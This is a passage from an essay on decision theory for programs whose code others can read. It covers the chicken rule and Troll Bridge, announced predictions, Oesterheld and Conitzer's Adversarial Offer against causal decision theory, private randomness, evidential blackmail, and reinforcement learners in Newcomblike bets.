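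In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when this kind of failure occurs for one class of agents. For each act, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Its choice then depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tests for each act. In the sealed bet, with ties going to Bet 2, the agent takes Bet 1 only if it tests −$10 first for Bet 2 and a higher payoff first for Bet 1. Testing the highest possible payoff first for each act is the only way to guarantee the best act in every problem.

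### Taking any act that one can prove one won't take

Testing $10 first works because the agent would take Bet 2 if it could prove that it won't. From that proof, it could also prove "if I take Bet 2, I get $10", because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. It would then record $10 and take Bet 2, which would make the original conclusion false. A sound proof system proves only truths, so it can't contain such a proof.

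The usual fix is to write this into the program. Before doing anything else, the program checks whether it can prove that it won't take some act. If it can, it takes that act at once. This is known as the chicken rule, and its inventors call it "playing chicken with the universe." Benson-Tilsen credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov and finds it unappealing because it makes the agent sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

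Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds a decision theory around it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is a close relative of FDT. It picks the policy that would have looked best before the agent observed anything. In Slepnev's proof-based version, the agent goes through three steps:

1. If it can prove that it doesn't return some act, it returns that act.
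2. For each act a, it finds a sum u for which it can prove "if I return a, I get u".
3. It returns the act with the highest sum.

The agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether a proof exists. Nobody can build one, so the theory defines a good choice but can't be run as a program.

Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and his argument also applies to the sealed form of Ahmed's case. From the settlement rules alone, the agent can prove that Bet 1 pays −$1 and Bet 2 pays +$1. Suppose it could also prove a different payoff, such as −$10 for Bet 2. Together with the true payoff, this would prove that the agent doesn't return Bet 2. The chicken rule would then make the agent return Bet 2, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, therefore, the agent finds only the true payoffs, takes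 Bet 2 and wins $1. In the sealed bet with Simone's payoffs, it proves that accepting costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses.

The agent gets the same result as EDT and FDT without working out what would have been different if its code had returned Bet 1. It needs only conditionals whose conditions it can't refute. Its calculation leaves out the ±$10 outcomes, which make Bet 1 attractive under CDT, because no proof leads to them.

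Soares and Fallenstein present a version of the method that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first act that provably leads to one of them. It works when it evaluates its own choice, but it can give bad advice to simpler programs. For example, if a program always returns Bet 2, one can prove that it never returns Bet 1. The statement "if it returns Bet 1, it gets $10" is then also provable, because its condition is false, so the method recommends Bet 1 to the program.

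The method also requires the agent to prove how much each bet pays, which it can't do for either bet on a noisy server. Slepnev's agent then breaks down, and Soares and Fallenstein's agent returns the first act in its list, which might well be Bet 1.

### Learning from occasional random choices

An agent that learns from experience could avoid proofs by sometimes taking each bet at random and recording what it pays. But Demski and Garrabrant stress that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to do so. Otherwise, it can treat its random choices as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary ones. A program that can read its whole snapshot can read the seed and work out when it will choose at random. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that doesn't need a seed, in which the agent takes a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

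An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from its unpredictable choices. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals once at random, she might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee the theft or sees it as a one-off. She could then conclude that stealing is safe, when a settled habit of stealing would cost her the job.

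The sealed bet doesn't have this problem, because the rerun uses the same seed. If the program takes Bet 2 at random, so does the rerun, and the program correctly learns that Bet 2 pays $1. But if the referee settles the bet using a forecast of the program's usual choice, a program that usually takes Bet 1 loses $10 whenever it tries Bet 2. It learns that Bet 2 is a bad bet, although a program that always took Bet 2 would win $1 every time.

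### Troll Bridge

The main objection to the chicken rule is a thought experiment by Sam Eisenstat, which *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. The proof-based agent wades, certain that the bridge would have blown up, although one would expect a sound reasoner to cross safely.

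A bookmaker can set the same trap in the sealed bet by adding a clause that makes Bet 2 pay −$10 if the chicken rule made the program return it. The referee can check this from a trace of the run. The trap works even if the program's proof system is sound, in which case the rule never acts and the clause never applies. To see why, let T be the sentence "if I return Bet 2, I get −$10".

- Suppose that T is provable and that the program returns Bet 2.
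- The program can't have returned Bet 2 for having the higher sum, because Bet 1 provably pays −$1. If it could also prove a better sum for Bet 2, the two sums would contradict each other. It could then prove that it doesn't return Bet 2, and the chicken rule would have acted first.
- So the chicken rule returned Bet 2, and under the new clause the program gets −$10.
- Hence, if T is provable, T is true.

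By Löb's theorem, T is provable. Because of a clause that never applies, the program compares −$10 with −$1, takes Bet 1 and loses $1.

A commenter on the post thinks the agent's reasoning is sane. An agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author concedes that a proof-based agent has some excuse for staying off a bridge it can't prove safe, but objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would be a disaster. To judge whether a move is mad, a chess player has to work out where it leads without assuming that only a mad player would make it. The objection seems right for the bet too, because the program's reasoning is circular. The program rejects Bet 2 only because returning it would be a sign of malfunction, but returning it would be a sign of malfunction only because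 the program rejects it.

Agents that weigh probabilities can also refuse to cross. In another version, an EDT agent follows the chicken rule in terms of credences, crossing at once if it gives crossing probability zero. The troll punishes only crossings of that kind. By a similar argument, the agent concludes that crossing ends in an explosion, however unlikely it thinks it is that its logic is faulty. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion. This is surprising because probabilities do help with some other problems that Löb's theorem causes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem's obstacle to agents preserving their own properties over time doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

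Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns which mathematical claims to trust may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and proves nothing about itself, can keep crossing if it starts optimistic enough. The problem therefore concerns agents that reason logically about their own code.

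A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested using proof length to tell genuine conditionals from spurious ones, calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its condition. Slepnev replied that tweaking the proof system to make some proofs longer can defeat such tests. Eisenstat originally devised Troll Bridge against a proposal of this kind, and *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a compact form of it, in which one act pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the other pays 5.

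*Troll Bridge* describes the result as a catch-22, because dropping the chicken rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but keeping the rule lets a troll exploit it. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether the answer is a full theory of logical counterfactuals or accepting that some problems are too hard. Proponents of policy-dependent source code expect to do without the rule, because they think a program that took the other bet would have had different code.

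### Announced predictions

The chicken rule makes a program contradict its own proofs about what it will do. A program can also contradict other people's predictions. Suppose the bookmaker works out the program's answer and tells it, "You will take Bet 1." The announcement is now part of the input, so the snapshot has changed and the bookmaker has to work out the answer again. If the program is written to do the opposite of any announced prediction, it returns Bet 2 after "Bet 1" and Bet 1 after "Bet 2", so both possible announcements are false.

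Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it. They conclude that a predictor facing such an agent either isn't accurate or doesn't share its prediction. The bookmaker can still know exactly what the program will do after each announcement, but can't give the program a true prediction of what it will do.

With two bets and two possible announcements, a program can respond in four ways. The table assumes that P is still about what the sealed snapshot yields, that the snapshot includes the announcement, and that the bookmaker picks whichever announcement earns it more.

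| The program's response | True announcements | Program's result if the bookmaker must tell the truth | Program's result if the bookmaker may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bet 1 | "Bet 1" | −$1 | −$1 |
| Always Bet 2 | "Bet 2" | +$1 | +$1 |
| Do as announced | Both | −$1 | −$1 |
| Do the opposite | None | No announcement is possible | −$1 |

If a program does whatever the bookmaker announces it will do, the bookmaker controls its choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as the predictor's power to select among the consistent possibilities, and point out that the agent's pattern of responses determines what those possibilities are. Doing the opposite of the announcement protects a program only from honest bookmakers. A dishonest one announces "Bet 2", and the program takes Bet 1 and loses.

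CDT always takes Bet 1. An EDT agent with any doubt about the announcement takes Bet 2, because the rerun gets the same announcement and will match its choice. But an EDT agent that is certain the announcement is true gives the other bet probability zero. If it ignores acts with probability zero, it takes the announced bet. A proof-based agent takes Bet 2 as long as it treats the announcement as text. If its designer adds announcements to its axioms, the agent can use "You will take Bet 2" to prove that it won't take Bet 1. The chicken rule then makes it take Bet 1, and it loses $1.

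The referee can therefore still settle the sealed bet after disclosure. The rerun has to include the announcement, and P is true or false whether or not the announcement was accurate. The referee can also still settle bets on the weights and on whether the machine followed its rules, by comparing files or recomputing the run. The referee can settle a bet on an earlier run's log too, although the log is a reliable guide to the present choice only if the earlier run received the same announcement.

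Nobody can offer a bet that depends on telling a program an accurate prediction of its answer in advance if the program does the opposite of whatever is predicted. The forecaster can still bet on what the program would do after a particular announcement, or keep the prediction secret until the program has answered.

If the forecaster seals a prediction by publishing a hash of "Bet 1" or "Bet 2", a bettor that sees the hash can run code to hash both phrases and find out which one matches. The forecaster therefore has to add a long, secret random number to the prediction before hashing it.

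## A seller who holds the buyer's source code

A forecaster with a sealed prediction can also sell the program something whose value depends on what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a sale, which they call the Adversarial Offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. If she expected the buyer to take box 1, for example, only box 2 contains money, and if she expected no purchase, both boxes contain $3. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

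A buyer who pays $1 for a box is betting that the seller predicted a different choice, and opening the box settles the bet. The box contains $3 if she was wrong and nothing if she was right. She is wrong with probability 0.25, so the box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. The buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase and would have lost nothing by not buying.

### Why causal decision theory buys a box

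Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller expected it to take box 1, box 2 or neither. They add up to 1. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more.

Buying a box has no effect on what the seller did yesterday, so CDT uses these probabilities as they stand. At least one box is then worth ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more after paying for it. The table gives the values for three sets of beliefs:

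| Credence that the seller expected box 1, box 2, neither | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | −$0.70 | +$1.70 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |

Declining is worth $0, so a CDT agent buys a box whatever it believes. After paying, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and it knew beforehand that it would.

In Ahmed's case, self-knowledge lets a CDT agent escape the loss if it is free to decline. Self-knowledge doesn't help in the Adversarial Offer, because CDT never ranks declining first. The surer the agent is that it will take box 1, the surer it is that box 2 is full, and if it is sure that it will buy nothing, both boxes look full. Simone's bet is closer to the Adversarial Offer than Ahmed's case is, but an agent that is sure it will accept Simone's bet would rather refuse it.

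Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case where a CDT agent voluntarily loses money, because Newcomb's problem doesn't provide one. The agent still gains $1,000 there, and it wouldn't pay more than that to play. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller profits from the agent's choice, so she has a reason to seek out CDT buyers.

If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller holds a snapshot of it, she can run a copy on the text of the offer, see which box it buys, and leave that box empty. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, she can predict such a program perfectly, however it works. The buyer then loses the full $1 on every purchase. For the reasons given earlier, the program can't protect itself by running its own code first, but those reasons don't apply to the seller because she is outside the program.

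An EDT agent treats buying a box as conclusive evidence that the box is empty, so it values either purchase at −$1 and buys nothing. An FDT agent also buys nothing, because it supposes that the seller's copy returns whatever its function returns. But FDT's answer depends on how the seller predicts. If she relied on a superficial statistic about the program's maker, an FDT agent would hold the contents of the boxes fixed and buy one, as a CDT agent would.

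### How accurate the seller has to be

The seller can make money with far less than 75% accuracy if she changes the prize. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + e, where e > 0, and puts $X instead of $3 in the boxes.

The buyer's least favorable beliefs give each box an even chance of containing money. CDT still recommends buying if ½X − 1 is greater than 0, so X has to be more than $2. The seller pays out X with probability ½ − e, so she makes money on average if (½ − e)X is less than 1. The prize must therefore satisfy

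2 < X < 2/(1 − 2e)

There is always room between the two limits when e is positive:

| Seller's accuracy | e | Prizes that work |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | $2.00 to $2.04 |
| 60% | 0.10 | $2.00 to $2.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | $2.00 to $4.00 |
| 99% | 0.49 | $2.00 to $100 |
| 100% | 0.50 | Any prize above $2 |

With the original $3, the seller needs to be right more than two thirds of the time. If she predicts by running a copy of the buyer on an imperfect server, her accuracy is the rate at which reruns agree. A 99% agreement rate is too low for Simone's bet, but it lets the seller offer up to $100 per box.

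### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer sometimes wins, so a defender of CDT might question what an average loss proves when the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case into a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She has not predicted whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will choose on Tuesday.

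A CDT buyer knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It treats that purchase like any other future event, so it accounts for the purchase and the prediction probably matching. It therefore expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Paying $0.20 to avoid that loses less, so the buyer pays, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

On Tuesday, the same agent would ignore the match between its purchase and the prediction, because it would then be choosing. The trouble comes from how the agent reasons on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday and knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, and so would a relative with access to the buyer's bank account.

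The order of the offers matters. If the seller sold a box first and only then offered to undo the purchase for a small fee, a buyer who foresaw this could expect to accept the offer and might not buy a box at all.

If the seller can predict a program perfectly, the program will lose $1 on Tuesday, so under CDT it should pay any amount less than $1 on Monday to cancel. The seller earns slightly less from this payment than from selling the box.

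### Whether such a seller could exist

A supporter of CDT could reply that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to predict better than a coin toss, and that people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. For example, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

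Neal gives a more detailed version of the reply when discussing Newcomb insurance, a related problem in which the participant chooses one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If she plans to bet that the predictor was wrong, CDT tells her to take two boxes whenever she leans towards one, and vice versa.

Neal imagines that the participant records her tentative choice by pressing a button, which she can press again to change it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but she can't tell exactly when time will run out. She keeps switching, so her final choice is effectively random. Neal concludes that it is unreasonable to forbid randomization in a test of CDT, because following CDT amounts to randomizing. The timing of each press also depends on things like stray thoughts about dinner and an uncomfortable chair, so predicting her choice with even 80% accuracy would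 require a detailed simulation of her mind.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could run these schemes on a person who deliberates in that way, but it doesn't protect a deterministic program. If a program switches between box 1 and box 2 and stops after one million steps, the seller's copy will stop on the same box. The final box would be unpredictable only if something outside the snapshot, such as a clock on the live machine, determined when the program stopped.

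Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that a program with known code doesn't count as following CDT. That conclusion would also leave engineers without advice for the agents they build.

### When a program has private randomness

The seller's scheme can fail if the buyer chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. If the seller fills exactly one box, the buyer has an even chance of finding $3. On average, a purchase is then worth ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to the buyer, and the seller loses money.

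Whether a program has such a coin depends on what the seller can see. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action a program will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. The paper's example is a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent who can predict the robot's random number generator wins every round, but one who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage.

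A seed in the snapshot gives a program no privacy from a seller who holds the snapshot. The program may return "box 1" for half of all seeds and "box 2" for the other half, but the seller runs it with the seed that it will use. A program has private randomness only if the number that decides its choice stays out of the seller's reach until she has sealed the boxes. There are several ways to arrange this:

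- The live machine draws the number from physical noise after the sealing, so the program is no longer deterministic.
- The server picks a new seed for each request after the sealing. This works against an outside seller, but not if the provider itself is the seller and can choose the seed.
- The buyer and the seller each contribute a number to the seed, and the buyer reveals its number only after the sealing.

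Rounding noise on a busy server is a poor substitute for a coin flip, even though it also comes from outside the snapshot, because it can leave the program's choice easy to predict. If the program still takes box 1 in nine runs out of ten, the seller can predict its choice 90% of the time. With a $3 prize, the buyer needs to take each box in at least a third of the runs to stop the seller from making a profit.

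An agent that follows CDT won't reliably use a private coin, even when it has one. Tossing the coin is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box, so the agent is willing to toss it only if the boxes look equally good. Even then, it has no reason to prefer the coin to a fixed rule such as "take box 1 in a tie", which the seller can read. She may also prevent the tie by adding one cent to box 1 whatever she predicts.

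An EDT agent prefers the coin. Tossing it is worth at least $0.50, compared with $0 for declining and −$1 for choosing a box without the coin. The agent would pay up to $0.50 for the coin. A CDT agent that is about to lose $1 would pay nothing for it, although the coin would improve its result by $1.50 on average.

In *Dicing with Death*, another of Ahmed's cases, the agent can pay for a randomizing device to evade an adversary who predicts its choices. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by examining both the device and the adversary's extraordinary predictive power. Doubts about that predictive power carry little weight when the adversary has a copy of the agent's program.

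Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. She may be able to predict that the program will toss a coin without knowing how the coin will land. But this does not reliably make money from a CDT agent, because an agent that thinks she expected a coin toss believes both boxes are empty and declines to buy.

A better method is to watch for the toss and remove the money if it happens. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT agent won't toss it. The agent picks a box without the coin and loses as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the seller might see a human buyer take out a coin or detect the relevant brain activity. If the buyer is a program, she could demand a log of every call to the random number generator before she hands over the box.

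### Choices that survive being made

Another defense adds to CDT the condition that a choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT's calculation once the agent knows it will make that choice. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Schwarz has assumed in his posts on decision theory that defenders of CDT should accept such a condition.

None of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable without a private coin. An agent that knows it will take one box prefers the other, and an agent that knows it will decline expects both boxes to be full and wants to buy one. Ratifiability therefore cannot guide a deterministic program's choice here.

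If the buyer has a private coin, taking each box with probability one half is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss, there is once again no ratifiable option. A buyer who knows it will toss the coin expects to find nothing and would rather decline.

James Joyce's version of ratification concerns the agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to Death in Damascus, a problem in which Carl can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost equivalent to $1,000. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. Joyce's procedure leaves Carl 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee, because at those values the savings from staying exactly offset the greater risk of meeting Death.

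Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine offering Carl a truly random coin for $1. Basing his choice on it would give him a real 50% chance of escaping a predictor who otherwise always finds him. But once his beliefs settle, Carl already thinks he has about that chance in either city, so CDT gives him no reason to pay. The program in the Adversarial Offer can likewise settle on 50% confidence that it will choose each box, but it still has to return one of them, and the seller already knows which.

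In the sealed bet, a CDT agent can reach the winning choice by considering that it might be the referee's rerun. The same reasoning might work here, since the seller also runs a copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a variant in which a seller who expects no purchase puts $3 in one box at random. The best policy in this variant is to buy nothing.

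Suppose a program expects both its live run and the seller's simulation to decline. If it is the live run, either box has an even chance of containing $3, so buying is worth $0.50. If it is the simulation, its answer may change where the money goes, but the live run won't buy a box, so nothing is lost. Buying therefore looks better as long as the program gives some credence to being the live run. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* concludes that CDT seems to need runs that randomize independently to reach the best policy, a condition that two runs with the same seed don't meet.

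### Accepting the loss or amending the theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the Adversarial Offer is a fair test of CDT, though some of the theory's defenders might object that it wasn't meant for such cases. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, they reply, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. They add that even if CDT weren't meant for such sales, we would still want some theory for predictable agents, including computer programs. That seems right, especially since anyone who can copy a CDT agent's files has a financial motive to arrange the sale.

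Others might accept the loss. In the two-day version, they can say that an agent may reasonably judge the same choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterward, and EDT does the same when the boxes are transparent. But the judgment changes in these cases because the agent loses its influence over the prediction or because its choice stops being evidence about the boxes. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new about it.

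Oesterheld and Conitzer add that it would be odd to ignore Dutch books here, since they are among the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility, and CDT is one version of that. They still advise caution about judging a theory by a series of choices. The single-day offer is the stronger objection to CDT because it avoids that worry, although the buyer loses only on average when the seller is fallible.

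Under an amendment called policy-CDT, the agent evaluates whole plans. On Monday, the plan "refuse to pay, then buy nothing" is $0.20 better than paying, so the agent refuses to pay. But the amendment makes no difference when there is only one choice, so the agent still buys a box in the original offer.

It is also unclear when the planning should start. If the agent follows the plan it would have chosen before its first decision, a trivial early decision can change what it should do later. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. It should then take one box, because on Thursday it could still have affected the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes after the prediction, so it should take both boxes.

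Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses the two-day offer alongside other sequential problems for CDT. Another case on his blog shows how evaluating plans can cost an agent money. The agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and the agent must take one of them. A psychologist has put $10 in the box she expects the agent to take if it goes right, and nothing in the other.

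Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she chose black or white. If it holds the contents fixed and compares plans, going right and taking either box is worth $5, so it takes the $7. If it treats its later choice as something she has probably foreseen, it goes right and gets $10. The second way of reasoning also led the buyer to pay $0.20 on Monday, so avoiding it helps the buyer but hurts this agent.

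Under a different amendment, the agent considers several sets of probabilities for the boxes being full, instead of just one. Box 1 is probably empty on one set, and box 2 is probably empty on another. The agent values each option using the set that gives that option the lowest expected value. If each box has a 25% chance of containing money on its worst set, buying either one is worth −$0.25. Declining is worth $0 on every set, so the agent declines. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every set.

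This amendment solves the Adversarial Offer without a coin, but the agent sometimes refuses both bets even though at least one must be favorable on any single set of probabilities. The amendment doesn't solve Ahmed's case, where Bet 1 looks better than Bet 2 on every set of probabilities.

Finally, one can give up the principle of causal dominance, which says to choose an act that is better in every state that the act doesn't affect. It is the reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Bet 1 in Ahmed's. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't insist on giving it up, but they call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to CDT in its orthodox form. For programs without private randomness, none of the replies seems to weaken that verdict, so one has to either accept the loss or change the theory.

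### Identical buyers and no prediction

In a proposal from an AI alignment forum, a bookmaker finds several very similar CDT agents and profits from their inability to coordinate, without predicting what any of them will do.

One such bet uses two copies of a program with the same input and seed. Each can buy a red ticket or a blue ticket for $1, or buy nothing. A ticket pays $3 unless the other copy buys the same color. Each CDT copy treats the other's choice as fixed, so by the calculation for the boxes, it expects a net gain of at least $0.50 from at least one color. Both copies then buy the same color, and each loses $1. The bookmaker only needs to know that they are copies, and doesn't have to read their code or run them in advance.

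If the agents are only similar, the probability that they match replaces the seller's accuracy. When both always buy a ticket and match with probability ½ + e, the bookmaker can profit with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e). A company that runs thousands of copies of one model could therefore face this bet even if it keeps the weights secret.

The copies can protect themselves if their inputs differ. Suppose one prompt contains the number 1 and the other the number 2, and each copy expects a copy with an odd number to buy red and a copy with an even number to buy blue. Both then follow the convention and gain $2. The bookmaker therefore has to make sure that nothing distinguishes the copies. An EDT copy avoids the loss without a convention, because it expects the other copy to match its choice and so buys nothing.

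### Which rule a developer should install

Once the seller has sealed the boxes, a defender of CDT can still argue that buying one is the rational choice. A developer instead has to work out how much money a program will make under each decision rule.

Sjölander's policymaker, who sets the decision theory of a whole population, faces this second question. Sjölander proves that installing CDT earns at least as much on average as installing EDT if the beliefs each theory uses are correct and the theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends.

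Both conditions can hold if the seller never examines the program. Suppose she fills box 1 on 60% of days and box 2 on the others, regardless of who is buying. A CDT agent that knows this takes box 1 and makes 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80 on average. An EDT agent does the same, since its choice is no evidence about which box is full.

When the seller reads the code, the second condition fails, because the installed theory affects the boxes directly. A program that follows CDT then makes −$1, and one that follows EDT or FDT makes $0. Sjölander also notes, in discussing Newcomb's problem, that a rule that randomizes might beat every rule that always recommends the same act. The table shows what a developer could expect from four rules in the Adversarial Offer, assuming that a seller who faces a private coin fills only one box unless she refuses to fill either:

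| Installed rule | Seller knows the seed | Coin is private | Coin is private, but a predicted toss empties both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a box without a coin | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Buy a box by coin toss | −$1 | +$0.50 | −$1 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Toss the coin only where it pays, otherwise buy nothing | $0 | +$0.50 | $0 |

An EDT agent that understands the offer follows the last rule. A developer could also write that rule into a program without settling which theory is true.

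The answer depends on when the developer gets to choose, as Soares and Fallenstein point out for the prisoner's dilemma between copies. CDT correctly recommends that someone who can rewrite one program after the copying make it defect, but someone writing the code that both copies will run should not make it follow CDT. Similarly, a developer who can change the buyer after the seller has sealed the boxes should make it take a box that the old version would have left, for a gain of $2. The seller can prevent this by checking that the live program's hash matches that of the file she examined.

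Private randomness may also put the developer at a disadvantage in other dealings. Kovařík and colleagues describe a robot that asks Alice to lend its owner, Bob, $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, Bob keeps the whole loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before she decides.

If the simulation reveals what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both sides do better than with no deal. If it reveals only probabilities, Bob can submit a robot that cooperates just over 83% of the time. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, those odds are just good enough for her to lend, but her expected gain from the loan doesn't cover what she paid. She therefore doesn't simulate, and without the simulation she has no reason to trust the robot, so she doesn't lend. Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which keeping some randomness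 private helps both sides, so the developer has to consider what kinds of dealings the program will have.

EDT is also vulnerable to some people who hold its code. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, a share-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts from the code whether the AI would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and she predicts the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts it would refuse. The message explains this rule.

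An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal and refusing would mean there is one. It pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. On average, a program that pays loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. CDT recommends refusing because paying can't affect whether the scandal exists. FDT also recommends refusing.

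Soares and Fallenstein's other blackmailer exploits CDT. She has a computer virus that will cost the AI at least $150 million unless it pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she is quite sure, from reading the code, that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. If she predicts correctly, a program that would refuse never faces the demand. FDT recommends refusing because it treats her prediction as dependent on the agent's answer, but a developer who installs that rule has to accept the larger loss if the blackmailer wrongly predicts that the AI will pay.

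## What trained systems do in these problems

A developer can write a decision rule into a program, but most developers of AI agents train a network instead. The network's response to a bet is then a by-product of its training, and researchers have to discover it by experiment or by studying the training method.

### Learning from repeated bets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its acts. A "value-based" agent estimates the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates after each reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what happens to such agents when the reward depends on both the act and the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each act.

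Their example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful days would probably go better. But once drivers learn that this type of car rarely takes risks, they may cut it off. The reward for driving carefully therefore depends on how often the car drives carefully.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based agent settles on a policy while still trying every act from time to time, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other act would yield more reward while that policy is in force. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not the individual act. Whatever the policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one, so the agent can settle only on taking both. It then receives 5 per round, whereas always taking one box would yield 10.

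Suppose a referee repeatedly offers a learning program the two bets in the standard table and settles each bet by running the program again. If the second run uses the same seed, the program learns to take Bet 2. Bell and colleagues observe that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem when the predictor tracks the act itself and the agent can't randomize unpredictably.

If the referee uses a new seed for the second run, the program learns the opposite. Let q be the probability that the program's current policy returns Bet 2. On average, Bet 1 pays 11q − 1 and Bet 2 pays 11q − 10, so Bet 1 pays $9 more at every q. The policy as a whole earns

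q(11q − 10) + (1 − q)(11q − 1) = 2q − 1

which is highest when the program always takes Bet 2. The table follows a program that starts out preferring Bet 2 and tries the other bet 10% of the time:

| Preferred bet | q | Bet 1 pays | Bet 2 pays | Program's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 2 | 0.9 | +$8.90 | −$0.10 | +$0.80 |
| Bet 1 | 0.1 | +$0.10 | −$8.90 | −$0.80 |
| Bet 1, trying Bet 2 only 1% of the time | 0.01 | −$0.89 | −$9.89 | −$0.98 |

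The program occasionally tries Bet 1, finds that it pays far better than its usual Bet 2, and switches. Bet 2 then looks terrible, so the program never goes back, although it was making money before it learned anything. It ends up choosing like a CDT agent without having any theory of choice. It could have stayed with Bet 2 only if it had stopped experimenting before it discovered what Bet 1 paid.

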